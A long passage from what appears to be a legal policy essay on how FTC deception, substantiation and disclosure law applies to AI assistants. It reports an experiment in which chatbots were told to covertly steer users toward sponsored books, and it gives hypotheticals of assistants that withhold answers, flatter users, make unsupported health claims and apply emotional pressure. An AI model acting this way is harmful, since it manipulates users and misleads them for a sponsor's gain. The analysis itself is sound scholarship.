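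Most cases would be harder to judge, because the statement refers to "ideologically motivated distortions", and identifying a distortion requires knowing roughly what the undistorted answer would have been. This is possible for a braking distance, but much harder for a question about the causes of a war or the state of a marriage. The FTC also cannot simply compare the answer with that of an unsteered model, because developers choose the training material and reward some answers over others in every model they build. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the statement reflects a misunderstanding of how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

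The FTC's examples make the worry more reasonable. They concern "equity", "historical injustices" and left-wing ideology, and Sayyed notes that they are all on the same political side. A test based on what users expect should apply equally to a company that secretly makes its assistant more conservative.

Sayyed proposes repairing the theory by limiting it to things that can be checked, such as whether the system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. The FTC would give up most arguments about political tone but keep the tyre case, in which the operator's records show which products the assistant could consider.

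### Can Section 5 override state law?

The FTC asserts that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That may be so, but ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5. The FTC's complaint about Colorado is more speculative. The agency predicts that a company might make its system less accurate to avoid liability for discrimination, and then hide the change from users.

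Colorado did not require the inaccuracy or the concealment. Zweifel-Keegan also points out that the original act's "broad duty" applied only where AI was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. Most conversations with a chatbot do not involve such decisions.

Federal law can displace state law without saying so in three main ways, and ICLE finds that none fits this case. The first applies when federal law occupies a whole field, but courts have long let state consumer protection laws operate beside the FTC Act. The second applies when a company can't obey both laws, but here it can, by following Colorado's rules and telling its users that it does, which is the remedy the FTC itself offers. The third applies when state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Moriarty thinks the FTC relies on this theory, and notes that FTC chairman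 Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

The statement's own remedy therefore defeats most of its argument against state law. The argument still supports a narrower point, which both Sayyed and ICLE would accept, that a company that has deceived its customers cannot defend itself by saying it was complying with a state law.

### Hidden sponsors and longer conversations

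The theory is much stronger when the hidden aim is to make money from the user. Szóka and colleagues, who reject nearly everything else in the proposal, concede that product advice may be deceptive if a hidden financial interest shapes it. They note that the FTC has long taken this view of search engines that fail to label sponsored results. Moriarty writes that, under the statement's logic, users might reasonably expect, among other things, product recommendations free of paid partners' interests.

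Most of the objections are much weaker when a company has paid for the steering. The FTC can find the payment in a contract and the instruction to favour the payer in the system's settings, so it does not have to decide which tyre is best or which view of history is correct. Materiality is also easier to show. Many people would look elsewhere if they knew that a tyre company had paid for their assistant's advice, but it is less clear how many would change assistants over a slight political slant. A paid recommendation is also much closer to ordinary advertising than an answer about politics is.

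Competition also protects users less from hidden sponsorship than from political slant. Szóka and colleagues argue that people can put the same question to several assistants and judge each one's bias. That may work for politics, where a slant can be fairly easy to see. But if three assistants recommend three different tyres, a driver can't tell which recommendation a sponsor paid for, because honest advisers often disagree about tyres.

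The FTC hardly needs a new theory for plain sponsorship, since failing to disclose that a seller paid to have its pushchair recommended was probably deceptive already. The theory adds more when no seller has paid for a recommendation. Suppose the company behind a general-purpose assistant earns commission on everything users buy through it, and tells the assistant to prefer expensive products. Every statement in an answer may be true, but the user asked for a suitable pushchair and the assistant was also trying to find an expensive one. Customers would expect something like this on a shop's own website, but many probably would not expect it from a general-purpose assistant. The FTC could test that with a survey.

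The theory may even cover the pushchair assistant that learned from experience which product sells best. If the operator trained it to increase sales, the operator chose an aim that users did not know about, and it seems fair to call this steering even if nobody told the assistant to favour that product. The term is harder to apply to an operator that rewarded good user ratings and ended up with an assistant that flatters users. Users would mostly expect an assistant to try to please them, and the flattery looks more like a technical failure, at least until the operator notices it and decides to keep it.

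Answers tuned to prolong use fall between sponsorship and ideology. A company might train its assistant to keep people talking, and the assistant might learn to hold back the most useful part of an answer. A user who asks when a tax return is due might then get the date only after three rounds of background. The FTC's argument applies almost exactly here, because the company could have provided a better answer but trained its system to withhold it. The argument applies less well to an assistant that answers at once and then offers to draft a covering letter, because the offer may keep the user there for another ten minutes but may also be helpful.

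The FTC would also have to show that users did not expect the assistant to be designed to hold their attention. People know that television channels and free apps want their attention, and a survey might find that they assume the same of chatbots. If they do, there is no false belief to correct. Materiality could also be hard to show, because the user of a free service loses time rather than money. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company charged by the message, or if it advertised the assistant as a way to save time but trained it to take longer.

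Companion chatbots are probably the hardest case for this theory. Someone who opens one late at night for company has, in a sense, asked for a long conversation, so a system that prolongs it is partly doing what they requested. If the developer also discloses that it designed the companion to keep people talking, its aim is no longer hidden, and the theory gives no further grounds for objecting when a user stays until four in the morning.

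## Can the duty to have evidence for a claim apply to claims an AI generates?

To prove that an operator misled users about an assistant's aims, the FTC may need a survey of what those users expected. Starting with the duty of substantiation is easier, because the FTC can pick an objective claim, ask the company what evidence it had when it made the claim, and bring a case if it had none. This works well when the company wrote the claim, but less well for generated claims, which are the factual statements an AI system makes to a user.

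### A sunburn remedy and the "reasonable basis"

The duty to have evidence for a claim comes from a case that the FTC dismissed. Pfizer had advertised on television that Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy, "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". It had not tested either claim on people, and injecting Un-Burn into guinea pigs had shown only that nothing in the formula inactivated one of its anaesthetic ingredients. Otherwise, Pfizer's marketing director relied on assurances from the company's medical staff, a review of the literature on the two active ingredients, and competitors' advertisements.

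In its 1972 Pfizer opinion, the FTC held that making a factual claim about a product without a reasonable basis is unfair to the buyer, who bears the risk that the product won't work when neither side has good grounds for believing that it will. Later proof is therefore no defence. The company must have done its research before marketing the product and must have relied on it, so the FTC disregarded the clinical experts whom Pfizer contacted only when preparing for trial. *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?* (Shaheen, Mudge and Russell, 2011) reprints the opinion in full.

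The FTC's lawyers had argued that only well-controlled scientific tests were adequate evidence. The Commission disagreed, because medical literature or clinical experience might be enough for some claims. Pfizer had pointed to both, but the lawyers had concentrated on the missing tests and had not shown that relying on other evidence was unreasonable. The Commission therefore found the evidence inconclusive and dropped the complaint. One commissioner objected that this left Pfizer unable to challenge the new rule in court. The Commission did reject Pfizer's defence that it could say whatever sellers of similar products were already saying, writing that restating the argument was "sufficient to refute it".

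The amount of evidence a company needs depends on what lawyers now call the Pfizer factors. The 1972 opinion listed five:

- the type of claim and how specific it is
- the type of product
- the possible consequences if the claim is false
- how much consumers rely on the claim
- what kind of evidence is available, and how easily

The FTC's 1984 policy statement keeps the claim, the product and the consequences of a false claim as factors, and adds the benefits of a true claim, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. It leaves out reliance, although its list is not exhaustive. Under either version, a safety claim about a dangerous product needs much stronger support than a claim that could cost the buyer a few dollars.

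This flexibility makes the duty hard to apply in advance. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, objected that an advertiser could weigh every factor and the FTC could then weigh the same factors and reach the opposite result. This is a much bigger problem for a company whose assistant makes thousands of claims a day than for one planning a single television campaign.

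### Pomegranate juice and the standard for health claims

For health and safety claims, the FTC normally expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. For many health claims, experts accept only a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to the product or to a comparison such as a placebo.

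Companies have been able to dispute what this standard requires. In 2009 a trial judge refused to hold the supplement seller Lane Labs in contempt of an earlier order, because credible experts disagreed about the evidence and the company had sought expert advice before relying on it. An appeals court later told the judge to reexamine the claims one by one. By then, as Shaheen and colleagues describe, the FTC had begun writing stricter terms into its settlements, such as requiring two clinical trials to support certain claims.

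The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly approved this approach in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). POM and its owners had spent more than $35 million on pomegranate research, and advertised that the company's juice and supplements could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In one study, ten patients drank the juice for a year and nine did not. An indicator of plaque in the drinkers' neck arteries fell by up to 30%. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference between juice and a placebo. POM later promoted the 30% figure in a $1 million campaign that mentioned neither of the larger trials.

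The court distinguished between an efficacy claim, that a product works, and an establishment claim, that science has shown it works. For an efficacy claim, a company needs a reasonable basis under the Pfizer factors. For an establishment claim, it needs the particular proof it mentions or, if the claim is general, such as "medically proven", enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists. Medical researchers had testified that specialists would want randomised trials before accepting that any product treats these diseases, so the court agreed that POM needed trials for both kinds of claim.

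The court also upheld an order that POM have at least one such trial before making any future disease claim, but it rejected the FTC's demand for two. It reasoned that a blanket two-trial rule might deny consumers "useful, truthful information" about products that can treat or prevent serious disease (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015). A company with weaker evidence may still describe it if it discloses the limits effectively. POM had called some of its studies "promising" or "preliminary", but the court did not think that was enough.

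### One sentence about blood pressure

A health shop puts an AI assistant on its website. A customer writes that a nurse has just measured their blood pressure at 150 over 95. They would rather not take tablets, and they ask whether the shop sells anything that might help. The assistant recommends a $24 bottle of herbal capsules and adds, "These lower blood pressure, usually within eight weeks." No employee wrote that sentence or anything like it, and the shop's files on the capsules contain only the price, the ingredients and the manufacturer's leaflet, which cites no studies.

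The type of claim counts heavily against the shop because the claim is express, specific and about treating a medical condition. POM needed a randomised trial for that sort of claim. If the assistant had also said "studies show", the shop would have made an establishment claim and would need the studies too.

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a customer who takes the supplement cannot tell from experience whether it works. If the claim is false, the customer wastes $24 and may also put off effective treatment and have a stroke.

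The benefits of a truthful claim support a more lenient standard, because many people dislike taking tablets and would want to know about a cheap capsule that worked as well. It is less clear whether the cost of evidence also supports leniency. Blood pressure is easy to measure and the effect supposedly appears within eight weeks, so the manufacturer could probably afford a trial. A shop with 3,000 products cannot run trials on all of them, but it can read published research or ask its suppliers for theirs.

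Experts would probably expect a randomised trial here, as they did for heart disease in POM's case. The customer's reliance on the claim, a factor on the 1972 list, also strengthens the case against the shop, because the customer supplied a personal reading and asked for advice about it.

On these facts, the shop needed at least one sound trial but had only a leaflet. It broke the rule when the assistant sent the message, and that would be true even if an excellent trial published the following year showed that the capsules work.

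The 1984 statement applies to objective claims about "the item or service advertised", however the company conveys them. It clearly covers a shop's AI assistant recommending the shop's own stock. It probably does not cover a general-purpose assistant that gives the same bad advice about capsules its operator neither sells nor earns money from, although that advice could do just as much harm.

### What does "before the claim is made" mean?

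The shop needed evidence that the capsules lower blood pressure, and it could have looked for that evidence on the day it first stocked them. It therefore had a chance to gather evidence for the claim, even though the sentence making the claim did not exist until the assistant wrote it. A good trial on file would have supported the claim however the assistant worded it.

The shop might also say that it could not have predicted the claim. The FTC has faced a similar problem with implied claims, which advertisers may not realise they are making. In its 1984 statement, the FTC accepts that firms are unlikely to have evidence for such claims, but says they should generally be aware of reasonable interpretations and will need prior support for them. The same reasoning applies to an assistant's predictable answers. A shop that sells herbal capsules through a talking assistant should expect customers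 to ask what the capsules do. It has a better excuse for claims it had no reason to expect.

The company must rely on the evidence as well as possess it. A language model may have been trained on a sound trial of the capsules and on hundreds of advertisements for similar products, and it is hard to tell which led to its claim. If the advertisements did, the shop is in much the same position as Pfizer was when it copied its competitors' claims. Even if the trial did, a court would probably not find that the shop relied on it, because the shop neither had it nor knew about it.

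It would be different if the assistant searched a database of medical studies before answering and based its reply on a trial it found there. The shop would then have a record of evidence obtained before the claim was made, even if only seconds before. But in *Pfizer*, the FTC wanted to know whether a company's scientific advisers were qualified and whether they gave informed, unbiased judgments. The shop would therefore need to show that its system interprets trials competently, including those with disappointing results. An assistant that found POM's study of 19 patients but missed the trial of 289 would give a bad answer even though the shop had evidence on file for it.

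A company that looks for support only after the FTC writes to it is usually too late. Under the 1984 statement, the agency may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered, and how broad an order should be. But the agency does not let companies create entirely new support to replace what they lacked.

### Is the company responsible for what its chatbot says?

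All of this assumes that the law treats the assistant's statement as the company's own. A Canadian small-claims tribunal did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to another page on the site, which stated that the airline did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this argument remarkable and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's statements. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees.

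The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned negligence rather than advertising law. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and in 2022 it may have been following a script. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to an AI-generated statement. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so liability depended on how the company had managed the chatbot as well as on the false answer.

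A later American ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), favoured the company. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the statement, and partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The health shop's position seems closer to Air Canada's, because both businesses were telling a customer about something they sold, and the customer had good reason to think they knew the facts.

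The FTC would not have to prove carelessness if it sought only an order against future violations. In such cases, according to the D.C. Circuit, the FTC Act imposes strict liability and makes no exception for people who spread false advertising unwittingly. The shop could not avoid the order by showing that it didn't know what the AI would say. It is harder to decide what the order should require the shop to do.

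### Limiting the assistant to approved claims

An order could require the shop to list every objective claim it can support about each product, keep the evidence on file, and prevent the assistant from making any other objective claims. Of the possible adaptations, this is the closest to existing law, because the list would be a large collection of the kind of report the FTC described in *Pfizer*. The FTC noted there that a written report, made in good faith before marketing and clear about the evidence for each claim, would have gone a considerable way towards showing a reasonable basis.

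Limiting the assistant to a list of supported claims would be expensive. With ten claims for each of 3,000 products, the shop would have to support and update 30,000 entries. Many would be trivial, such as the number of capsules in a bottle, but customers are more likely to ask about the difficult ones. The assistant would also become less useful. If a customer asked whether the capsules were safe to take with a common medicine, and the list did not cover it, the assistant would have to decline even if any pharmacist knew the answer. The court's worry in POM's case about losing useful, truthful information would then apply to thousands of ordinary questions.

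Approved claims can also mislead. Suppose the list includes "supports healthy circulation", for which the shop has modest evidence. The phrase is fairly vague on a label, but in reply to a customer who has just reported a blood pressure reading of 150 over 95, it sounds like a promise to lower it. The shop needs evidence for that implied claim as well. In *Pfizer*, the FTC asked whether evidence about Un-Burn's separate ingredients held for the finished product, and for different skin types and degrees of sunburn. Likewise, a trial on healthy adults may provide little evidence about a customer who mentions that she is pregnant. The shop would have to approve answers to whole types of question, which is considerably harder than approving sentences.

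### Proving that the system rarely makes things up

The shop could instead gather evidence about the assistant. Before launch, the shop would put a large sample of realistic questions to the assistant, have qualified people check the answers, and show that the error rate was acceptable for that use. The Pfizer factors could help set the acceptable rate, which would be much lower for claims about treating disease than for claims about the colour of a bottle. Advertising law already accepts statistical evidence in some cases. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* describes an order that barred a seller of spectacles from advertising "discount prices" without a statistically significant survey of local prices.

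When a model does not answer a question correctly, it may have admitted that it does not know, or it may have guessed. The share of questions it answers correctly does not distinguish between the two. A tester could do so by taking only the questions the model fails to answer correctly and counting how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance.

If two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, one with a guessing rate of 60% gives wrong answers to 300 of the remaining 500 and admits ignorance on the other 200. One with a rate of 4% gives 20 wrong answers. A model with a high guessing rate may still make fewer mistakes overall than one with a low rate if it answers more questions correctly.

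The guessing rate measures something close to what substantiation law prohibits. In a 1977 decision, which Shaheen and colleagues quote, the FTC said that a product claim implies to buyers that it is not "mere surmise or wishful thinking". A model that answers without knowing presents surmise confidently. The law is stricter than the guessing rate in one respect, because it also prohibits lucky guesses, which the measure would count as correct answers.

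A model's score on a general knowledge test would not be enough evidence for the shop, because its assistant combines the model with the shop's own instructions and product data, either of which could make the assistant more or less reliable. The FTC's remark about testing the finished product rather than its ingredients applies here almost word for word.

Proper testing would be expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the shop would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors, and the questions would have to resemble those its customers ask. It would have to repeat much of this testing whenever it changed the model. A small shop could hardly manage this alone, but the company supplying the assistant could spread the cost across many shops.

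A low average error rate can also still mean a lot of harm. If the assistant makes a million claims a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false claims. Those errors may also lean in one direction. At the same error rate, an assistant whose errors all exaggerate what the shop's products can do is much worse than one that sometimes undersells them. This is a particular danger when a company has trained its model to sell, as with the watch-case pitch that came to include a false claim about silicone. A regulator should therefore check whether the errors tend to exaggerate the products, as well as how many there are.

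A good error rate also would not excuse a false claim. The shop might use it to show that it had a reasonable basis for relying on its assistant, but the FTC can charge falsity separately from lack of evidence. If the capsules do nothing for blood pressure, the customer has still received a false and important claim. The error rate would be more useful in deciding whether the case was worth bringing.

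### Supporting only the marketing

The least demanding option is to require evidence only for a company's promotional claims about its system. The FTC already requires such evidence. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the agency's director of consumer protection, cites the FTC's complaint against Workado, which allegedly advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate when internal tests on non-academic text showed 53.2%.

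This places little burden on companies, because they choose the claims and can test them in advance. But it does almost nothing about what the assistant says about the capsules. The shop would need some evidence to advertise "expert health advice", but it could avoid that duty by calling the assistant "Ask Daisy" and making no promises. Daisy could then go on telling people that herbs lower their blood pressure. Companies would have a reason to write more modest slogans without improving the answers.

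It is also hard to explain why the law should stop there. According to Kim, a lawyer at Covington, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wants the agency to enforce existing laws when illegal conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not". If a human employee in the shop's online chat had made the same claim about the capsules, the shop would have needed evidence for it. Exempting the assistant would treat AI differently and give the shop a good reason to replace the employee.

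A combination of approved claims and error testing seems more sensible. For disease, safety and drug interactions, the shop could restrict its assistant to claims the shop has already checked, since these are relatively few and a mistake could be serious. For questions about flavours or sizes, a tested error rate should be enough. This follows the Pfizer factors fairly closely, and it would give companies more certainty than weighing those factors for every sentence. The shop would also need to test whether the assistant detects when a casual question has become a medical one.

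### Persuasion with nothing to substantiate

Even a perfect system of evidence would cover only objective claims. It would cover some selective uses of true facts, because these can imply a broader objective claim. POM's 30% figure came from a real study, but POM used it to imply that the juice had proven benefits for the heart, and that claim needed support.

An assistant can select facts without implying anything so definite. It could tell the customer that the capsules are plant-based, cost less than a coffee a week and are the shop's most reordered herbal product, but leave out that tablets have far better evidence behind them. The shop can support each statement from its sales records and the label. If a copy test showed that customers took the statements to mean that the capsules lower blood pressure, the duty would apply to that claim too. If customers only came to like the capsules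 more, the shop would have no further claim to support, although the omission might still be deceptive.

The duty to have evidence is even harder to apply to emotional pressure. Suppose the customer has mentioned that their father died of a stroke, and the assistant replies, "You've been putting this off since your father died. Isn't it time you did something for yourself?" The only facts in that message came from the customer. The rest is a question, so the FTC cannot ask the shop to support it with a clinical trial.

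## Do labels and disclosures protect people from AI persuasion?

The health shop cannot produce evidence for a question about a customer's dead father, but the law can require it to disclose that its assistant is there to sell. Disclosure rules concern who is paying for a message, so they apply whether the message is a true statement, a false one or a question. They also leave the company and the customer free to do business, so they appeal to people who distrust stronger rules.

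A label protects a customer only if they notice it and then treat the message differently. Researchers have known for years that many people don't notice labels, and experiments with AI systems now suggest that even those who do may be about as easy to persuade as they would be without a label.

### What the rules require

The FTC has wanted people to be able to recognise advertisements since at least 1967. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) traces the principle to a newspaper column that described meals at local restaurants and named the head waiter. The column looked like a review but was advertising, so the FTC suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" next to it in clear type. The agency also warned that some advertisements copy an article so exactly that this caption becomes meaningless.

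Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), anyone endorsing a product must disclose a connection with the seller if people would not reasonably expect the connection and it might affect how much weight they give the endorsement. In the same guides, the FTC considers it misleading for a website that reviews headphones to rank some higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site. An AI assistant that favours its partners' headphones does much the same thing. A company can't avoid the rule by using a machine as the endorser, since the FTC treats "virtual endorsers" like human ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Influencer Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025).

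These disclosures must be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC now defines as "difficult to miss and easily understandable by ordinary consumers" (quoted in JD Supra, *FTC Updates Its Endorsement Guides*). Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), online disclosures must be unavoidable. A label that people see only after clicking generally comes too late, like other late corrections. Spoken disclosures must be loud and slow enough to follow, which matters for voice assistants.

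The most demanding part of the policy is that the FTC judges a disclosure by whether reasonable consumers actually recognize the advertisement as advertising. A company can print "Sponsored" in the usual place and still break the law if too many people miss the label.

An advertisement in a box below a chatbot's answer is fairly easy to judge because it resembles a paid search result. A sponsored answer is closer to an FTC staff example in which a wood stain manufacturer pays a home improvement show to make a video. The show's expert builder recommends the stain, and viewers would take the recommendation as the builder's own opinion, so the show must disclose the payment before they play the video. An assistant that recommends the stain because its operator was paid would need a disclosure before or beside the recommendation. FTC staff have also written that people should know if a commercial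 relationship is steering an AI product's response towards a particular product or seller.

Some paid placements do not need a label. In another staff example, a sunglasses maker pays for characters in a video game to wear its brand. The game makes no factual claims about the sunglasses, and players probably don't care why they are there. By the same reasoning, an assistant could probably write a story in which a bear drinks a sponsor's cocoa without labeling it, but the story would need a label if the bear said that the cocoa helps people sleep.

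European law is stricter about paid search results. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) always treats showing them without clearly disclosing the payment as unfair, so a regulator does not have to prove that the payment affected anyone's choice. It is unclear whether a chatbot's conversational answer counts as a search result.

### How chatbots carry advertising now

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). They are shown to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to label them as sponsored and keep them visually separate from the answer.

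Most ads in ChatGPT appear below a response. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, separate systems run the ads, advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's responses, and ChatGPT cannot normally see which ads a user has been shown. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

To choose an advertisement in ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns, then runs an auction among advertisers, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). If personalisation is on, the system can also draw on past chats and on what ChatGPT remembers about the user. With personalisation off, advertisements are still matched to the current chat. The "sponsored" label shows that a company paid for the advertisement, but users must open a menu and select "About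 this ad" to learn why they saw it.

In September 2026 OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", which businesses pay for and which act somewhat like salespeople. After clicking an advertisement, some users can start a labelled conversation with the agent and ask it questions before visiting the business's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes this conversation as distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers".

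Google shows sponsored listings alongside the answers in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October, it announced that it would show ads in ten more countries and, in the United States, after follow-up questions, with clear labels (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The following month, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) described sponsored carousels of phones and cases after two turns of one conversation. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google also plans to show ads in Gemini, using the conversation to identify when someone might want to buy something.

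OpenAI tells users that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If a payment did influence an answer, the FTC could rely on that express promise and would not have to infer one from a slogan, as it tried to do in its 2026 statement on steering.

### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

The best evidence on AI assistants that sell products comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a real catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

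About 400 people took part in each of five conditions. In the first, they used an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books towards the top with no disclosure. In the other four, they talked to one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the second condition, the chatbot placed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the third, it was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In the fourth, it had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored". In the fifth, it was instructed to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so.

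| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in people keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books placed high | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat with sponsored books placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
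| Active persuasion with concealed intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from search to chat slightly increased the share of people choosing sponsored books, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share more than doubled when the models were told to persuade. Results did not differ significantly between the five models.

The assistants rarely needed to lie to promote sponsored books. Outright false claims were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of those books than of others. They more often attached caveats to the unsponsored books, described them flatly and matched the sponsored ones to what the reader had said. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more caveats and flat descriptions, but the researchers did not vary these techniques experimentally, so they cannot be sure the techniques caused the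 choices.

The detection score measures how accurately people identified the promoted books, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Most failures came from not noticing bias at all. With active persuasion and no label, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had favoured. Concealment reduced the share reporting bias to 14.6%. It also made the assistants less effective, apparently because they had to praise the sponsored books less and describe the others more fairly.

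### What the label did and did not change

The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score. They also cut the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but this drop was not statistically significant. The paper's finding that labels do not significantly reduce persuasion is based on this result.

The labels could still have had an effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the paper's standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The researchers planned their sample to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The labelled and unlabelled versions were also tested in separate studies about two weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

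Even so, a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with about a quarter when the assistant only placed it first. Labels may have had a modest benefit in this experiment, but they are unlikely to have cancelled out the persuasion.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not connect it to the assistant's arguments. The "Sponsored" label identifies only the book as advertising, so a reader may not realize that the assistant's warning about a competing book's slow middle chapters is also part of the sales pitch. Labeling also did not make the assistants more restrained, and some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

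After the choice, the researchers offered each participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the assistants created genuine conviction. That seems generous, because about two-thirds of participants took $1 instead of a book they had just chosen from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Participants whom the assistant had steered placed about the same low value on their books as everyone else did.

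The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let people choose again. In the persuasion conditions, about a third of people had kept their books. That share fell by about five points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept them. The fall was as large in the labelled condition as in the unlabelled ones. If people had understood from the labels what was going on, the debriefing should have surprised them less.

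The study has other limitations. Choosing the wrong novel does little harm, and people might examine a sponsor's claims more carefully before buying a laptop or a pension. The study covered one short session, and months of use could make people more trusting or more suspicious. The sponsored books were also chosen at random. A real advertiser would pay to promote a book to readers already likely to want it, which might make the persuasion stronger but also less harmful.

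In the labelled condition, the company labelled every promoted book and warned participants in advance, which is more than many advertisers do. Yet most participants could not correctly identify what the assistant had promoted. Because the FTC judges a label by whether people recognise the advertising, a regulator could argue that this label failed. The company could reply that the survey question was about bias, and that someone who read "Sponsored" may have considered the promotion open and therefore unbiased. A copy test with a direct question about which recommendations were advertisements would help to settle the dispute.

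### Web articles and influencers

Older research mostly found a different weakness, which is that people often don't recognise advertising even when it is labelled. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people an online advertisement in the form of a news article, with disclosures that varied in position and wording. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Recognition was higher when the label was in the middle or at the bottom rather than at the top, and when it said "advertising" or "sponsored" rather than something vaguer. People who recognised the advertisement generally thought less of it.

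FTC staff got more encouraging results by improving the labels on real websites. In 2014 and 2015, they used eye-tracking to compare how 48 people responded to original pages and to versions with clearer wording, larger text and more visible borders. *User Interaction with Digital Platforms* (Lew and Raval, 2026) reports that recognition of advertisements rose from 47% to 68%, and that people spent 21% less time looking at advertisements once they recognised them. Nearly a third of the advertisements still went unrecognised with the improved labels. The study was small, and Covington & Burling's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) notes that it relied on the administrators' judgement of whether someone had recognised an advertisement and did not test each design change separately.

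A good label on a web page can change behaviour because the reader can look elsewhere. The same is probably true of an ad in a box below a ChatGPT answer. A label is much less effective when the sponsored recommendation is inside the answer, because the reader can't skip the advertising without skipping the advice they asked for. This may be why labels seem to have had less effect in the book experiment, although the studies measured different things.

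Social media influencers are probably the closest human precedent for a friendly assistant with a hidden sponsor. Disclosure rules can't help their followers when influencers leave out the labels, which they often do. In a February 2024 report, the European Commission and national authorities found that 97% of the 576 influencers they checked posted commercial content, but only about 20% systematically disclosed it.

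Stricter disclosure rules may also increase the amount of advertising. Ershov and Mitchell, in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared Instagram influencers in Germany, where disclosure rules had become stricter, with those in Spain. They found signs that German influencers posted more sponsored content afterwards, although they had to infer hidden sponsorship from the wording of posts. One possible explanation is that a label makes advertising respectable, so influencers who worry about deceiving followers accept more deals once there is an approved way to disclose them. An AI company might reason similarly about sponsored answers.

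### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Some disclosure laws cover whether the speaker is a machine, rather than who the sponsor is. Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. Utah requires businesses to say they are using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and Maine requires a notice where a reasonable consumer might mistake a chatbot for a person. New York's law on companion chatbots requires a notice at the start and a reminder at least every three hours during continued use. Starting on 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI unless this is already obvious.

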